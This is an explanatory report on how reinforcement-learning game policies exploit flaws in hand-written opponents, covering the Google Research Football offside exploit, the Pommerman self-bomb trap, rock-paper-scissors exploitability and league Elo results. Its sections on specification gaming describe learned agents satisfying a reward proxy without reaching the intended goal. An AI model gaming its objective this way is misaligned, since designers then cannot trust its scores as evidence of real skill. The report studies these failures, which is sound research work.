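# How Learned Game-Playing Policies Exploit Flaws in Scripted Opponents

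## Scripted opponents and what a policy learns from them

A scripted opponent is a computer player that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand. It does not learn, so it keeps playing by the same rules however often it loses in the same way. Video game players call such opponents bots or the built-in AI. Machine learning researchers use them to train programs that learn to play games and to measure how well those programs play. A learning program sometimes wins by finding a flaw in the script and exploiting it repeatedly, as when a team in a football simulator learned to lure the built-in team offside. The score looks the same as it would after good play, and the difference tends to show only when the opponent changes.

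### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

The programs in this report learn by reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes the basic loop. An agent (the learning program) observes its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and in the cases that follow it is usually a neural network. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per game.

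A policy learns by trial and error. It starts out acting more or less at random, and the learning algorithm plays many games with it, making the actions that led to high reward more probable. The designer supplies the environment and the reward, which are the algorithm's only sources of information about the goal of the game. In football, the reward can be as simple as +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. The designer presumably hopes for passing, marking and sensible shots, but this reward has no terms for them.

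### Why researchers write opponents by hand

A policy learning a competitive game needs an opponent, and it needs far more games than people are willing to play. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator whose longest benchmark runs took 500 million steps, or about 167,000 full matches. The simulator runs roughly 140 million steps a day on one six-core computer, so simulating the matches alone takes under four days. A rule-based bot controls the opposing team. It needs little computing power, whereas a neural network in its place would need its own computation at every step.

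The simulator also has a mode without randomness, in which a fixed policy playing the fixed bot produces the same match every time, so a researcher can trace a change in the result to a change in the policy. A single number between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the bot reacts and makes decisions. Kurach and colleagues suggest 0.05 for an easy opponent, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.95 for a hard one. The simulator's three benchmark tasks are to win a full match at each of these levels, which lets researchers compare new algorithms on the same tasks. In 2019, the algorithms that the team tried came out ahead of the hard bot only after 500 million steps, and only with an extra reward for moving the ball towards the opposing goal.

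The strength setting changes the bot's speed but not its rules. A faster bot reacts sooner to the same cues, so a mistake in its logic can be present at all three levels.

Researchers still use scripted opponents to test and train learned policies. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested learned players of a four-player card game against three hand-written ones: a player that picks any legal move at random, a "Greedy" player that plays its weakest legal combination, and a "Smart" player that weighs several features of its hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against both learned opponents and hand-crafted weak ones, some too aggressive and some too cautious.

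### How a fixed opponent turns two players into one

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If s is the current state, a the learner's action and b the opponent's action, the rules of the game and any chance events fix a probability P(s′|s,a,b) for each possible next state s′. The learner chooses a but has no control over b.

Now let a script choose b. In state s it plays action b with some probability σ(b|s), and these probabilities never change. The learner can then average over everything the script might do:

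P′(s′|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the opponent's action, so the rule gives the next state from the current state and the learner's own action, as in a single-player game. The same averaging works for the reward. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, use this step to compute good replies to fixed opponents and describe it as absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already noted that when the opponents' policy is fixed, they "can be considered part of the world", and an ordinary single-player learning algorithm is enough.

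Suppose a striker can dribble left or right past a scripted defender, and gets through whenever the defender steps the other way. Suppose also that a programming oversight makes the defender step left nine times in ten from this position. Averaging over the defender's moves then gives a probability of 0.9 for getting past on the right and 0.1 on the left. The learning algorithm treats the 0.9 as a fact about this position, just like the speed of the ball or the width of the goal, because P′ doesn't distinguish the rules of football from a programmer's mistake. A human defender beaten ten times on the same side would start to cover it, but the script never does, so dribbling right keeps working for as long as training lasts, and each success makes the policy more likely to do it again.

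### A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose a script plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The game has only one state, so a policy is just a choice of how often to play each move.

Against this script, paper beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Rock wins a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0. Scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25. Mixing the three moves earns a weighted average of these scores, so no policy can do better than always playing paper. The policy that scores highest against a given opponent is called the best response to that opponent, so always playing paper is the best response to this script.

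Always playing paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors. This kind of weakness is usually measured by exploitability, which *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) defines for the first player as v minus the lowest average score that any opponent can hold the policy to. Here v is the value of the game, the average score that a player can secure against any opponent by playing as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible. The script has an exploitability of 0.25, which is the average score its best response earns against it.

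| Policy | Average per round against the script | Average against the opponent best suited to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |

In the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone, both players choose each move a third of the time. No opponent can beat this policy on average, but it also gains nothing from the script's bias toward rock, so training only against the script gives a learner no incentive to adopt it. The policy in the last row of the table is a compromise that keeps two thirds of the gain against the script and cuts the worst-case loss to a third. The training reward doesn't favour this policy either, because the worst-case opponent never appears in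 training.

A state can hold more than this. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 bots, most of them hand-written, from two programming competitions of the early 2000s. The bots play matches of 1,000 rounds. One always plays rock. Another, CopyBot, plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move, so the formula above holds only if the learner can see the last round. The learner's best response is then to play scissors after rock, paper after scissors, and rock after paper, which wins every round from the second onwards. This cycle is also completely predictable, and an opponent that noticed it would win every round in turn.

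The formula can fail when a script's moves depend on memory or other information that the learner cannot observe. Bighashdel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each player remembers everything it has observed and done, and by letting the state represent that whole history. Without such an assumption, the problem can become very hard. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that even in a tiny game, a fixed opponent whose moves depend on the history can keep a learner well short of the best policy that uses only the current state. The number of games this can last grows exponentially with the length of each game, and is on the order of a million for a game of twenty steps. This is a worst case, though, and many hand-written bots are nothing like it. The simplest ones in the rock-paper-scissors collection ignore their opponent entirely or use only the previous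 round.

### How exploitable hand-written opponents are

In most games nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because that would require searching every possible opponent. The usual substitute is to train a new policy against the one under test and measure how much the new policy wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained policy might win more.

Lanctot and colleagues did this for all 43 bots. They trained eight learners against each bot, using two algorithms with four memory lengths each, and recorded the highest score among the eight. These scores ranged from 4.8 to the maximum of 1,000 points per match, with an average of 420. Some bots were deliberately weak, which inflates the average, but 25 were competition entries written to win. Even a serious script can therefore lose heavily to a learner that practises against it.

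Learning to beat a fixed opponent can be quick. St-Pierre and colleagues took partly random programs for Go, chess and two other board games, and fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Each seed gives a version of the program that always responds to the same moves in the same way. They then let a simple learner choose, game by game, which of its own seeds to use against one of these fixed versions. In fewer than 128 games it found a seed that won every time. The learner could do this without understanding Go because the opponent repeated its losing game whenever the learner reused the winning seed.

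Training against a script does not guarantee that a learner will find the best response to it. Patwa trained one policy only against copies of the Smart card player and another by self-play, which means training against current or earlier copies of the learning policy itself. In tests against three Smart players, where an evenly matched player would win 25% of games, the specialist won 37.8% and the self-play policy, which had never met the script, won 43.5%. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps steering the game into the same few situations, so the learner explores too little. The gap may also arise because the self-play policy learns from all four seats in each game, while the specialist learns from only one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result is still a useful warning that real training can stop short of the best response, which is what perfect training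 against a script would reach.

### Testing a policy against opponents it has not met

The obvious way to check a policy trained against scripts is to test it against a held-out opponent, which is one it did not meet in training. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learner against 33 of their bots and tested it on the other 10, then repeated this with 50 different sets of 10. The learner scored about 220 points a match when it trained and tested on the same population, but 120 to 130 against bots it had never met.

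The learner kept more than half of its profit against bots it had not trained on, which suggests that the bots share some habits and that it had learned a general way of spotting them. The rest of the profit was specific to the bots in its training. This learner trained against 33 varied opponents, and a policy that trains against a single script is much less likely to learn anything general.

An average over held-out opponents can still hide a serious weakness. St-Pierre and colleagues say a program overfits when it scores well by the measure its designers used to build it and poorly otherwise, as when programmers keep every change that helps against program X and end up with a program that loses to program Y. In their chess experiment, they chose the seed with the best record against a set of known opponents. It won about 53.5% of its games against the original randomised program, a modest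 improvement that carried over to seeds outside the original set. But a player that mixed several seeds in Nash equilibrium proportions beat the chosen seed in 80% of games when moving second and 86% when moving first.

Self-play removes the script by having the policy play against a copy of itself. The opponent is still part of the environment for the learner, and Murphy's averaging formula for self-play is almost the same as the one above, except that σ now changes whenever the policy does. If the policy discovers that dribbling right always works, its copy faces the same trick and training pushes the copy to stop it, so the trick stops working. The opponent also improves at the learner's pace, which keeps matches close. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how policies can cycle, forgetting how to beat earlier versions of themselves, and Murphy warns that in games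 with hidden information the resulting policy can be easy to exploit.

Self-play can also produce a policy that wins less from scripted opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained the same algorithm only against a second learner of its own kind, the best version earned about 16 points a match from the 43 bots, compared with 220 for the learner that had trained against them. But it was also hard to beat, and no bot took more than about 9 points a match from it.

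### The task as written and the task as meant

That question of purpose connects scripted opponents to a wider problem in the design of learning systems. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the title phrase as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a scripted opponent is part of it too. A specification gap is a difference between the task the designer meant and the task as implemented, with its reward, rules, opponent and software.

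Always playing paper falls into such a gap only if the designer wanted a good player of rock-paper-scissors. In that case, training maximised a proxy objective, the score against the script, as a measurable substitute for general skill. If the designer wanted to take as many points as possible from this particular script, the policy achieved that goal perfectly. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem*, for example, trains against flawed players so that it will learn to profit from their flaws. Most published cases are less clear, because a benchmark that sets the goal of beating the built-in bot does not explain the purpose of that goal, and researchers disagree about which cases count as specification gaming. Each case therefore raises the question of whether the designer wanted a policy that beats a particular opponent or one that plays the game well.

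## Football: luring the built-in team offside

One of the best-documented exploits of a scripted opponent comes from Google Research Football, the simulator from the previous section. Neural networks controlling a five-a-side team learned to exploit the built-in team's habit of running offside, using the resulting free kicks to win the ball instead of defending. The researchers also entered their agents in a public league, which provides some evidence of how well this kind of training carried over to other opponents.

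### The simulator and its built-in team

In their announcement, *Introducing Google Research Football*, Kurach and Bachem (2019) describe the engine as a heavily modified version of GameplayFootball, an open-source video game by Bastiaan Konings Schuiling. It simulates a match with goals, fouls, corners, penalty kicks and offsides. Kurach and colleagues say the built-in team also comes from GameplayFootball, although the announcement calls it hand-engineered for the benchmark. A video game opponent only has to give people an enjoyable match, so it can still have weaknesses that a learner will find over many thousands of matches.

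In this simulator's single-player mode, the learner controls one footballer at a time, and the script that runs the opposing team also moves the learner's other players. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) describes this scripted movement as basic football behaviour. In the multi-player mode, the learner chooses an action for every footballer it controls from a short list that includes running in a direction, passing and shooting. Most of these studies leave out a further action that returns a player to the script's control. Offside tactics depend on where a whole team stands, so a learner has much more scope for them in the multi-player mode.

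### The offside rule

The offside rule stops attackers from waiting beside the opposing goal for a long pass. Under the International Football Association Board's *Laws of the Game*, a player is in an offside position when any part of the body except the arms is past halfway and closer to the opposing goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. This is an offence only if the player is there when a teammate plays the ball and then gets involved, for example by receiving the pass. The other team gets a free kick where the offence occurred.

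The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so the second-last is usually the deepest of the other defenders. This defender's position sets the offside line, which the defending team can shift by moving its players. If every defender except the goalkeeper runs past the halfway line, the offside line stays at halfway, because nobody can be offside in their own half. Any attacker who has crossed halfway ahead of the ball is then in an offside position.

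Human teams deliberately lure opponents offside. *The Offside Trap*, a coaching guide, describes defenders who all step upfield together just before a pass, leaving the leading striker offside behind them. The tactic is legal but risky. A striker who stays onside by delaying the run half a second has only the goalkeeper to beat, and so does a player who dribbles through the line instead of passing. Teams that face an offside trap learn to do both.

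Offside is a setting in the simulator. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), a study that searches for weaknesses in trained football policies, switches it on and defines it almost as the official laws do, with a free kick to the other team. Researchers can also switch it off when they write a new scenario. GRF-MARL's *Scenarios*, the documentation for a set of football training tools, does this for one small practice drill.

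### What the learned team did

The case comes from *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) compared neural network designs for controlling several players at once. They were not looking for exploits. Their teams played five-a-side and received +1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and +0.1 for advancing the ball towards the opposing goal. Some agents trained for 500 million frames against the built-in script, and others for 4.5 billion frames against opponents trained by self-play. Both kinds of opponent stayed fixed while the agents trained, so each was part of the environment in the sense of the previous section.

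The script had no rule to keep its players onside. They ran into offside positions and their teammates passed to them anyway, so the learned team could win possession by drawing them offside. It did this instead of marking attackers or tackling the player with the ball.

The fault was entirely in the script. The simulator applied the offside rule as its designers intended, and the learned team used the rule correctly. A human team would be sensible to do the same against opponents who didn't know the rule. But training gave the learned team no incentive to develop any other defence, so it would have almost no defence against an opponent that stays onside.

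The reward explains why training would settle on this. Its only term for defence is the −1 for conceding a goal, which a team avoids equally well by tackling an attacker or by leaving the attacker offside. Marking and tackling are hard to learn because several players have to react to the ball and to each other, and one player's mistake can undo the others' work. Running upfield is easier. Against people it would often lead to a goal at the other end, but the scripted team rarely took advantage of it, and nothing else in training showed the risk.

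### The same tactic in eleven-a-side

A group in China and London, with no authors in common with the Google team, found the same behaviour in full matches. For *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained teams from scratch against the bot at difficulty 1.0, above the simulator's official hard level. On their largest machine, the policy won 80% of matches after about five hours of training. All of their trained policies ended up playing in the same style.

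In replay images from the paper, all the learned players stand in the opponents' half, and the bot's team runs offside. A learned player takes the free kick and passes to a teammate, who charges forward and shoots. Pushing up also helps the attack, because the learned players are already close to the opposing goal when they get the ball back.

One of their experiments suggests that this style needs little defending. In a run that had failed to learn with equal weights on goals scored and conceded, the team started beating the bot once the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding. Learning was fastest at a fifth of the original penalty, and the win rate was also high with no penalty at all. The paper gives two possible explanations. Large penalties may have made training unstable over such long matches, or the policy may not have needed the penalty because charging forward both attacked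 and won the ball back. The second explanation fits the replays, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The policies also learned the tactic without much help from their inputs. A larger set of inputs that included offside information slowed learning against the scripted bot. The researchers suggest that this information matters little against the bot. They restored it for later training against learned opponents, where a team needs it to avoid the other side's offside traps.

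Shang and colleagues say the script has no rule to keep its players onside, while Song and colleagues write that its logic "sometimes does not recognize offside cases" and that its defence is also weak. The difference may come from the version of the game, five-a-side or eleven-a-side, or may just be wording. The weakness was still there at the bot's highest setting.

A second paper from largely the same group, *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), compared seven learning algorithms. Two never learned to win a full match. The other five won 95–99% of five-a-side matches and 45–60% of eleven-a-side matches, and all learned similar policies. Their defenders repeatedly moved forward together to catch the bot's attackers offside. In attack, most of the team distracted the bot's defenders while one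 player went through a weak point and shot. The researchers had hoped for more passing and more varied styles.

The tactic appeared with five algorithms, in two sizes of match, and in work by two separate groups, which is good evidence that the script produces it. But an offside trap alone does not prove that a policy is exploiting a script, since the project page *offside strategy* reports that teams trained by self-play have also learned one. The evidence pointing to the script is that its players keep making the same mistake however often they lose the ball because of it.

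### Why the plainer network scored higher

The exploit also affected the comparison Shang and colleagues set out to make between two network designs. Their baseline was a standard convolutional network, which processes the pitch much as it would an image. The alternative added an attention module, which explicitly connects the players so that the network can take each teammate's actions into account when choosing a player's move. The researchers expected this to help with cooperation, but the baseline scored higher against the script.

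A team could beat the script by exploiting its weakness, which took little cooperation, so the researchers did not take this result as evidence that attention makes a football team worse. Every player can run upfield without considering the others in any detail, so attention's extra connections contribute little, and the network still has to learn how to use them. A simpler network can then do better by finding the exploit sooner or relying on it more fully.

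On their project page, Shang and colleagues call the built-in team "very simple and exploitable" and the self-play opponent much harder and more robust. They conclude that results against the self-play opponent better reflect how well an algorithm handles tasks that need complex cooperation, and they base their case for attention on those results.

This argument carries some risk, because researchers who prefer one method can always find a reason to discount a test on which it lost. Here the reason is fairly convincing, since the replays show the exploit and Song and colleagues found it again with different networks. A direct measurement, such as how often each network's team won the ball through offside, would make the case stronger. Shang and colleagues published replays but no such count, so readers can't tell how many of the plainer network's extra goals came from the exploit.

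The same problem could affect any benchmark built on this script. A researcher who tested only against the built-in team would have picked the plainer network because it was better at exploiting that one opponent. Song and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that beating the hard bot does not show strong general skills, and that the charging style is itself easy to exploit because it overfits to a glitch in the bot.

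### How the agents did in a public league

A league is a broader test because an agent meets opponents it did not train against. Shang and colleagues entered their agents in a public league, where each played 300 games. The ratings were as follows.

| Player | Opponent in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in script | None (hand-written) | 1000 |
| Best agent trained against the script | Built-in script | 1048 |
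| Two self-play opponents | Copies of themselves | 1630 and 1659 |
| Two agents trained against the self-play opponents | Self-play opponents | 1841 and 1992 |

These are Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

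E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After 500 million frames of practice against the script, the best agent trained this way is rated only 48 points above it. That gives the agent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−48/400)), or about 57%, compared with 50% for two equal players.

The weaker of the two self-play opponents is rated 582 points above the agent trained against the script. The exponent is therefore −1.455 and the power of ten is about 0.035. This gives the self-play opponent an expected score of about 97%, leaving the other agent roughly three points from every hundred games.

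The 582-point gap is far too large to be luck, but chance could account for much of the 48-point gap. If the 300 games were independent and against evenly matched opponents, each rating would have a standard error of about 20 points, and the difference between two such ratings would have a standard error of about 28. The 48-point gap is less than twice that. This agent was also the best of those trained against the script, and the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. The league results are therefore only weak evidence that any of these agents was better than the script overall.

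The 57% is also only the score that the Elo ratings predict, and the agent's actual record against the script could be very different. Elo gives each player one rating based on its results against everyone it played. An agent could beat the script in nearly every game, lose to almost everyone else and still finish with a rating close to the script's. One would expect roughly this pattern from a team that relies on a single opponent's mistake.

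Results in this simulator do form such cycles. Kurach and colleagues trained one agent to beat the script and a second agent to beat the first. The second agent succeeded but did not beat the script. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven-a-side matches. No single scale of strength can describe three players like these. The ratings still measure how each agent did against the league as a whole, and the agents trained against the script did badly on that measure.

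### Other explanations for the gap in ratings

The agents trained against the script may have rated poorly because they had learned an exploit. The league results fit this explanation, but the agents differed in several other ways that could also explain the low ratings.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training. The agents that reached 1841 and 1992 trained for nine times as many frames as those that faced the script. Some of their advantage may come from extra practice at skills such as ball control and accurate shooting, which any opponent would have provided. More frames against the script might have helped the other agents too, or might equally have refined the exploit and left the defence as poor as before. Runs of equal length against each opponent would settle the matter, but Shang and colleagues do not report them.

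The agents in the league also did not all share one network design, so part of the gap may be due to attention or the researchers' other additions to the network. The learned policy controlled the goalkeeper when training against the script, but not when training against the self-play opponents. Neither difference looks large enough to explain hundreds of rating points, but without a controlled comparison this is only a guess.

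The script may also have simply been weak, which is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A team learns less from practising against a poor opponent than a good one, even if the poor opponent has no particular flaw to exploit. The league results don't show whether agents learned bad habits from the script or just learned too little. Someone could test this by adding a rule that keeps the script's players onside, training new agents against the repaired version and entering them in the same league. A large rise in their ratings would suggest that the offside flaw was the main problem, while ratings still near 1050 would point to the script's general weakness.

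The league treated the agents evenly in one respect, because each agent's training opponent, whether the script or a self-play opponent, was among the rated players. The agents rated 1841 and 1992 may owe some of their points to exploiting habits of their self-play opponents, just as the agents trained against the script had learned to exploit the script. Their ratings are therefore not a pure measure of general skill either.

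There is thus strong evidence that the exploit existed, but much weaker evidence of how far it lowered the ratings. A researcher could measure its effect on matches against the script with the simulator's existing offside setting, by having a trained team play the script with offside on and then off, without any further learning. With the rule off, the script's forwards could receive the ball behind the learned defence. The change in goals conceded would show how much the team had depended on offside calls.

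## Pommerman: trapping an opponent beside its own bomb

In Pommerman, a research game modelled on the video game Bomberman, learned policies beat the scripted opponent by trapping it beside its own bomb. The researchers who discovered this then wrote a version of the script that lays a bomb only when it is certain to kill. The football studies never made a similar repair to find out how much of their script's weakness came from the offside flaw.

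### The game and its built-in player

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game as a benchmark for learning among several players. Four players start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board, and in the team version the players in opposite corners are partners. The players act simultaneously, and at each step each one moves one cell, stays put or lays a bomb. A bomb explodes after ten steps and sends flames along its row and column. The flames kill any player they reach, including the one who laid the bomb. Bombs are also the only way through the wooden walls that separate the players at the start.

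A team wins once both opponents are dead. The game gives no reward until the end, when a win scores +1 and a loss −1. A match that lasts 800 steps is a draw, which the simulator also scores as −1 (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019, *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

SimpleAgent is the scripted player that comes with the game. It navigates with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and follows hand-written rules for collecting power-ups and laying a bomb when an opponent is near. RBC Borealis, the research lab whose team found the exploit, describes SimpleAgent as relatively good at avoiding blasts. But some power-ups let it lay several bombs at once, and it can then set off chain explosions or kill itself more often.

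Bombs are dangerous for a beginner too. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that a player who lays a bomb in a typical starting corner and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. Even in the middle of an empty board, the risk is 16%. A learner may need eight bombs to dig its way to an opponent, and if each carries a 40% risk, its chance of surviving them all is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. Resnick and colleagues had already noticed that policies tend to settle on never laying a bomb. Such a policy can't kill a careful opponent, but it can still beat SimpleAgent.

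### How the trap works

Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skynet* that it is not difficult to train a policy that beats SimpleAgent without laying a bomb. The policy blocks SimpleAgent from a diagonal position until SimpleAgent dies in the explosion of its own bomb.

RBC Borealis describes a sequence of moves its team saw in a preliminary experiment with policies trained against SimpleAgent. SimpleAgent lays a bomb in its own cell, then tries to step into a free cell next to it. The learner moves into the same free cell at the same time. Two players cannot share a cell, so the game sends both back to where they were. SimpleAgent keeps trying to leave, and the learner keeps blocking it until the bomb explodes.

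The diagonal position suits the trap because flames travel only along the bomb's row and column, so they miss a player standing there. The position also borders two of the four cells through which SimpleAgent could leave, and walls or the edge of the board may block the others. The learner still has to pick the right cell at every step, which it can do reliably only if SimpleAgent is predictable. An opponent that chose randomly between two exits would soon escape, and a wrong guess would leave the learner next to the bomb.

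As in football, the fault was in the script, and the rules of the game worked normally. Gao and colleagues trace the fault to SimpleAgent's hand-written rules for approaching enemies and laying bombs. A student project, Deep Agents, provides an apparently independent case. One of its agents, which the students named Bugfinder, trained against SimpleAgent on an empty 8 by 8 board and learned to win by exploiting a bug in SimpleAgent's code.

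Turning an opponent's bombs against it can also be good play. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes Navocado, the top learning agent in a 2018 competition, which learned to kick an opponent's bomb back towards its owner. Navocado had trained against other learning agents as well as SimpleAgent, and it could also clear walls, collect power-ups and attack. The policies that trapped SimpleAgent had stopped laying bombs altogether. RBC Borealis calls their play optimal against SimpleAgent but says it made them easy targets for other opponents.

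Gao and colleagues likewise state that these policies do not generalize to other types of opponent, but neither account gives match results. Part of the claim follows from the rules, since a team that never lays bombs can only draw with opponents that also lay none. No one has measured how often such a team would lose to opponents that use bombs well.

### Deceptive rewards

Gao and colleagues call the rewards in Pommerman "deceptive" because wins often come from opponents accidentally killing themselves. The learning algorithm has no information about what caused a win, so it reinforces whatever the learner happened to be doing at the time.

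*Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2018) calls such wins false positives and warns that they can reward a policy for staying in one place or wandering around the board. It calls a game that the learner loses through its own bomb a false negative. Both push a policy toward passive play, because false positives reward it for doing little and false negatives punish it for using bombs.

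A Pommerman team can often win by accident because its opponents blow themselves up. Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to copy SimpleAgent, fixed its habit of stepping back and forth between two cells, and played it against a team that never moves. The copy won 46% of the games. The motionless team won 34%, only because the copy kept blowing itself up. When the researchers added a filter that blocked steps into an imminent blast, the motionless team's wins fell to 3%.

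Luck of this kind should matter less over many games. An action that doesn't affect the result is rewarded in wins and penalized in losses, and these roughly cancel. But staying alive does affect the result, because the longer a learner survives, the more likely its opponents are to die first. Waiting therefore raises the average reward against a careless opponent, so more training strengthens the habit.

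In the diagonal trap, the learner's own moves cause the opponent's death, so the reward correctly credits them, unlike in an accidental death. The trap is deceptive only relative to the researchers' goal of a policy that could fight. RBC Borealis compares the exploit to one in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a learned agent scored more by staying in one spot than by finishing the race.

### Training against opponents that never lay bombs

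Gao and colleagues responded by changing the opponents. Their competition agent, Skynet, trained first against a team that never moves, then against SmartRandomNoBomb, a team whose players never lay bombs and move at random among the cells that a safety filter allows. Neither team can die by its own bombs, so Skynet had to kill its opponents itself. Skynet had a similar filter, which let it practise with bombs without constantly dying.

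Skynet's win rate reached about 70% against the motionless team but stayed below 20% against SmartRandomNoBomb. Nearly all the other games against SmartRandomNoBomb were draws, which Skynet's training scored as 0, so most games gave it little information about how to improve. Removing the accidental wins had made the reward more accurate but also much rarer. The version that entered the competition had played roughly 115,000 games against SmartRandomNoBomb.

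It is also unclear how much of Skynet's strength came from learning. Deep Agents reports that players that choose randomly among the moves the filter allows do about as well as the trained Skynet agents. If so, much of the skill needed at this level is avoiding one's own bombs.

### Changing one rule in SimpleAgent

The same group modified SimpleAgent to create CautiousAgent, which lays a bomb only when the bomb guarantees a kill. Skynet won about 70% of its games against a SimpleAgent team but only about 10% against a CautiousAgent team, with draws included in the total. In the 2018 competition, RBC Borealis also entered a cautious team, which finished seventh of 25, two places behind Skynet.

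Skynet had not trained against SimpleAgent, so overfitting to SimpleAgent cannot explain the fall from 70% to 10%. The fall shows how much of SimpleAgent's weakness lay in its rule for laying bombs. With that rule changed, the same pathfinding was enough to make a strong player.

The exploration study by Gao and colleagues supports this reading. Agents trained only against motionless opponents won 65% to 76% of their games against a SimpleAgent team. A policy that wins 70% of its games against SimpleAgent may therefore have learned nothing specific to it.

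But CautiousAgent doesn't isolate the effect of the diagonal trap, because a player that seldom lays bombs also avoids ordinary accidents and chain explosions. The Skynet paper does not report how many of SimpleAgent's deaths came from each cause. A better test would be to train one policy against SimpleAgent and another against CautiousAgent, then play both policies against both scripts.

Meisheri and colleagues tried a milder repair, keeping SimpleAgent's bombing rule but adding the filter against stepping into imminent blasts. Their best agent had played 60,000 of its training games against the original SimpleAgent. It won 78% of games against that version and 67% against the filtered one, while its losses rose from 9% to 19%. The agent thus kept most of its wins, although the filter would not save a SimpleAgent whose only way out was blocked.

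### Waiting for opponents to make mistakes

A learner can beat a careless opponent by outliving it, without trapping it. In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023) studied the version of Pommerman in which all four players fight each other. Their agents combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. In these simulations, the other three players behaved like SimpleAgent.

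One agent first learned from recorded games between SimpleAgents and won about 80% of its games against three of them. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 90%, but the agent moved less and less until it mostly stood still, dodging bombs when necessary and waiting for the others to get into trouble. Weil and colleagues expect this strategy to fail against better opponents and conclude that a win rate alone is not enough to judge a policy.

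They had trained these agents in a faster rewrite of the game, which had its own version of SimpleAgent. They then tested the agents in the official game against the original SimpleAgent. The results below are for agents whose search explored only their own moves.

| How the agent learned | Against the rewritten SimpleAgent | Against the original SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|
| From recorded games only | 78% won, 7% drawn | 78% won, 12% drawn |
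| From recorded games, then reinforcement learning | 94% won, 2% drawn | 65% won, 30% drawn |
| By reinforcement learning only | 82% won, 7% drawn | 74% won, 22% drawn |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning after training on recorded games was the best against the script it trained on and the worst against the original script. Nearly all the games it no longer won were draws. One would expect this from a policy that waits for its opponent's mistakes, since it stays safe when the opponent makes none but has no other way to win.

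The comparison used only 100 games per trained network in the official game, and the 65% varied by about nine percentage points between networks. A different form of search, which used no reinforcement learning and also explored the nearest opponent's moves, fell from 91% to 66%. Wrong assumptions about the opponents during search may therefore explain part of the drop.

Agents trained by self-play also became passive in preliminary experiments by Weil and colleagues, so passive play doesn't require a scripted opponent. A likely reason is that a player's own bombs are dangerous whoever the opponent is.

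### How the opponent affects exploration

Meisheri and colleagues mapped where their best agent went and where it laid bombs in 50 games against each type of opponent. It explored most widely against opponents that never move or never lay bombs. These opponents cannot break through the wooden walls around their starting areas, so the agent has to find them. The agent explored less against the ordinary SimpleAgent and could wait for that opponent to come to it.

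This agent had learned to hunt opponents and to wait. In reinforcement learning, it played first against a motionless team, then against SimpleAgents that could not lay bombs, and finally against the ordinary SimpleAgent. A second agent, which started from the same copy of SimpleAgent but skipped the first two stages, stopped laying bombs even to clear walls. It stayed in its own quarter of the board and won mostly when opponents killed themselves or its teammate killed them.

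The second agent's results depended heavily on how careful its opponents were. Its team won 71% of games against the copy of SimpleAgent described earlier, which often blew itself up, but only 23% once that copy had the filter against stepping into blasts. The agent used the same never-bombing policy in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the opponent's mistakes.

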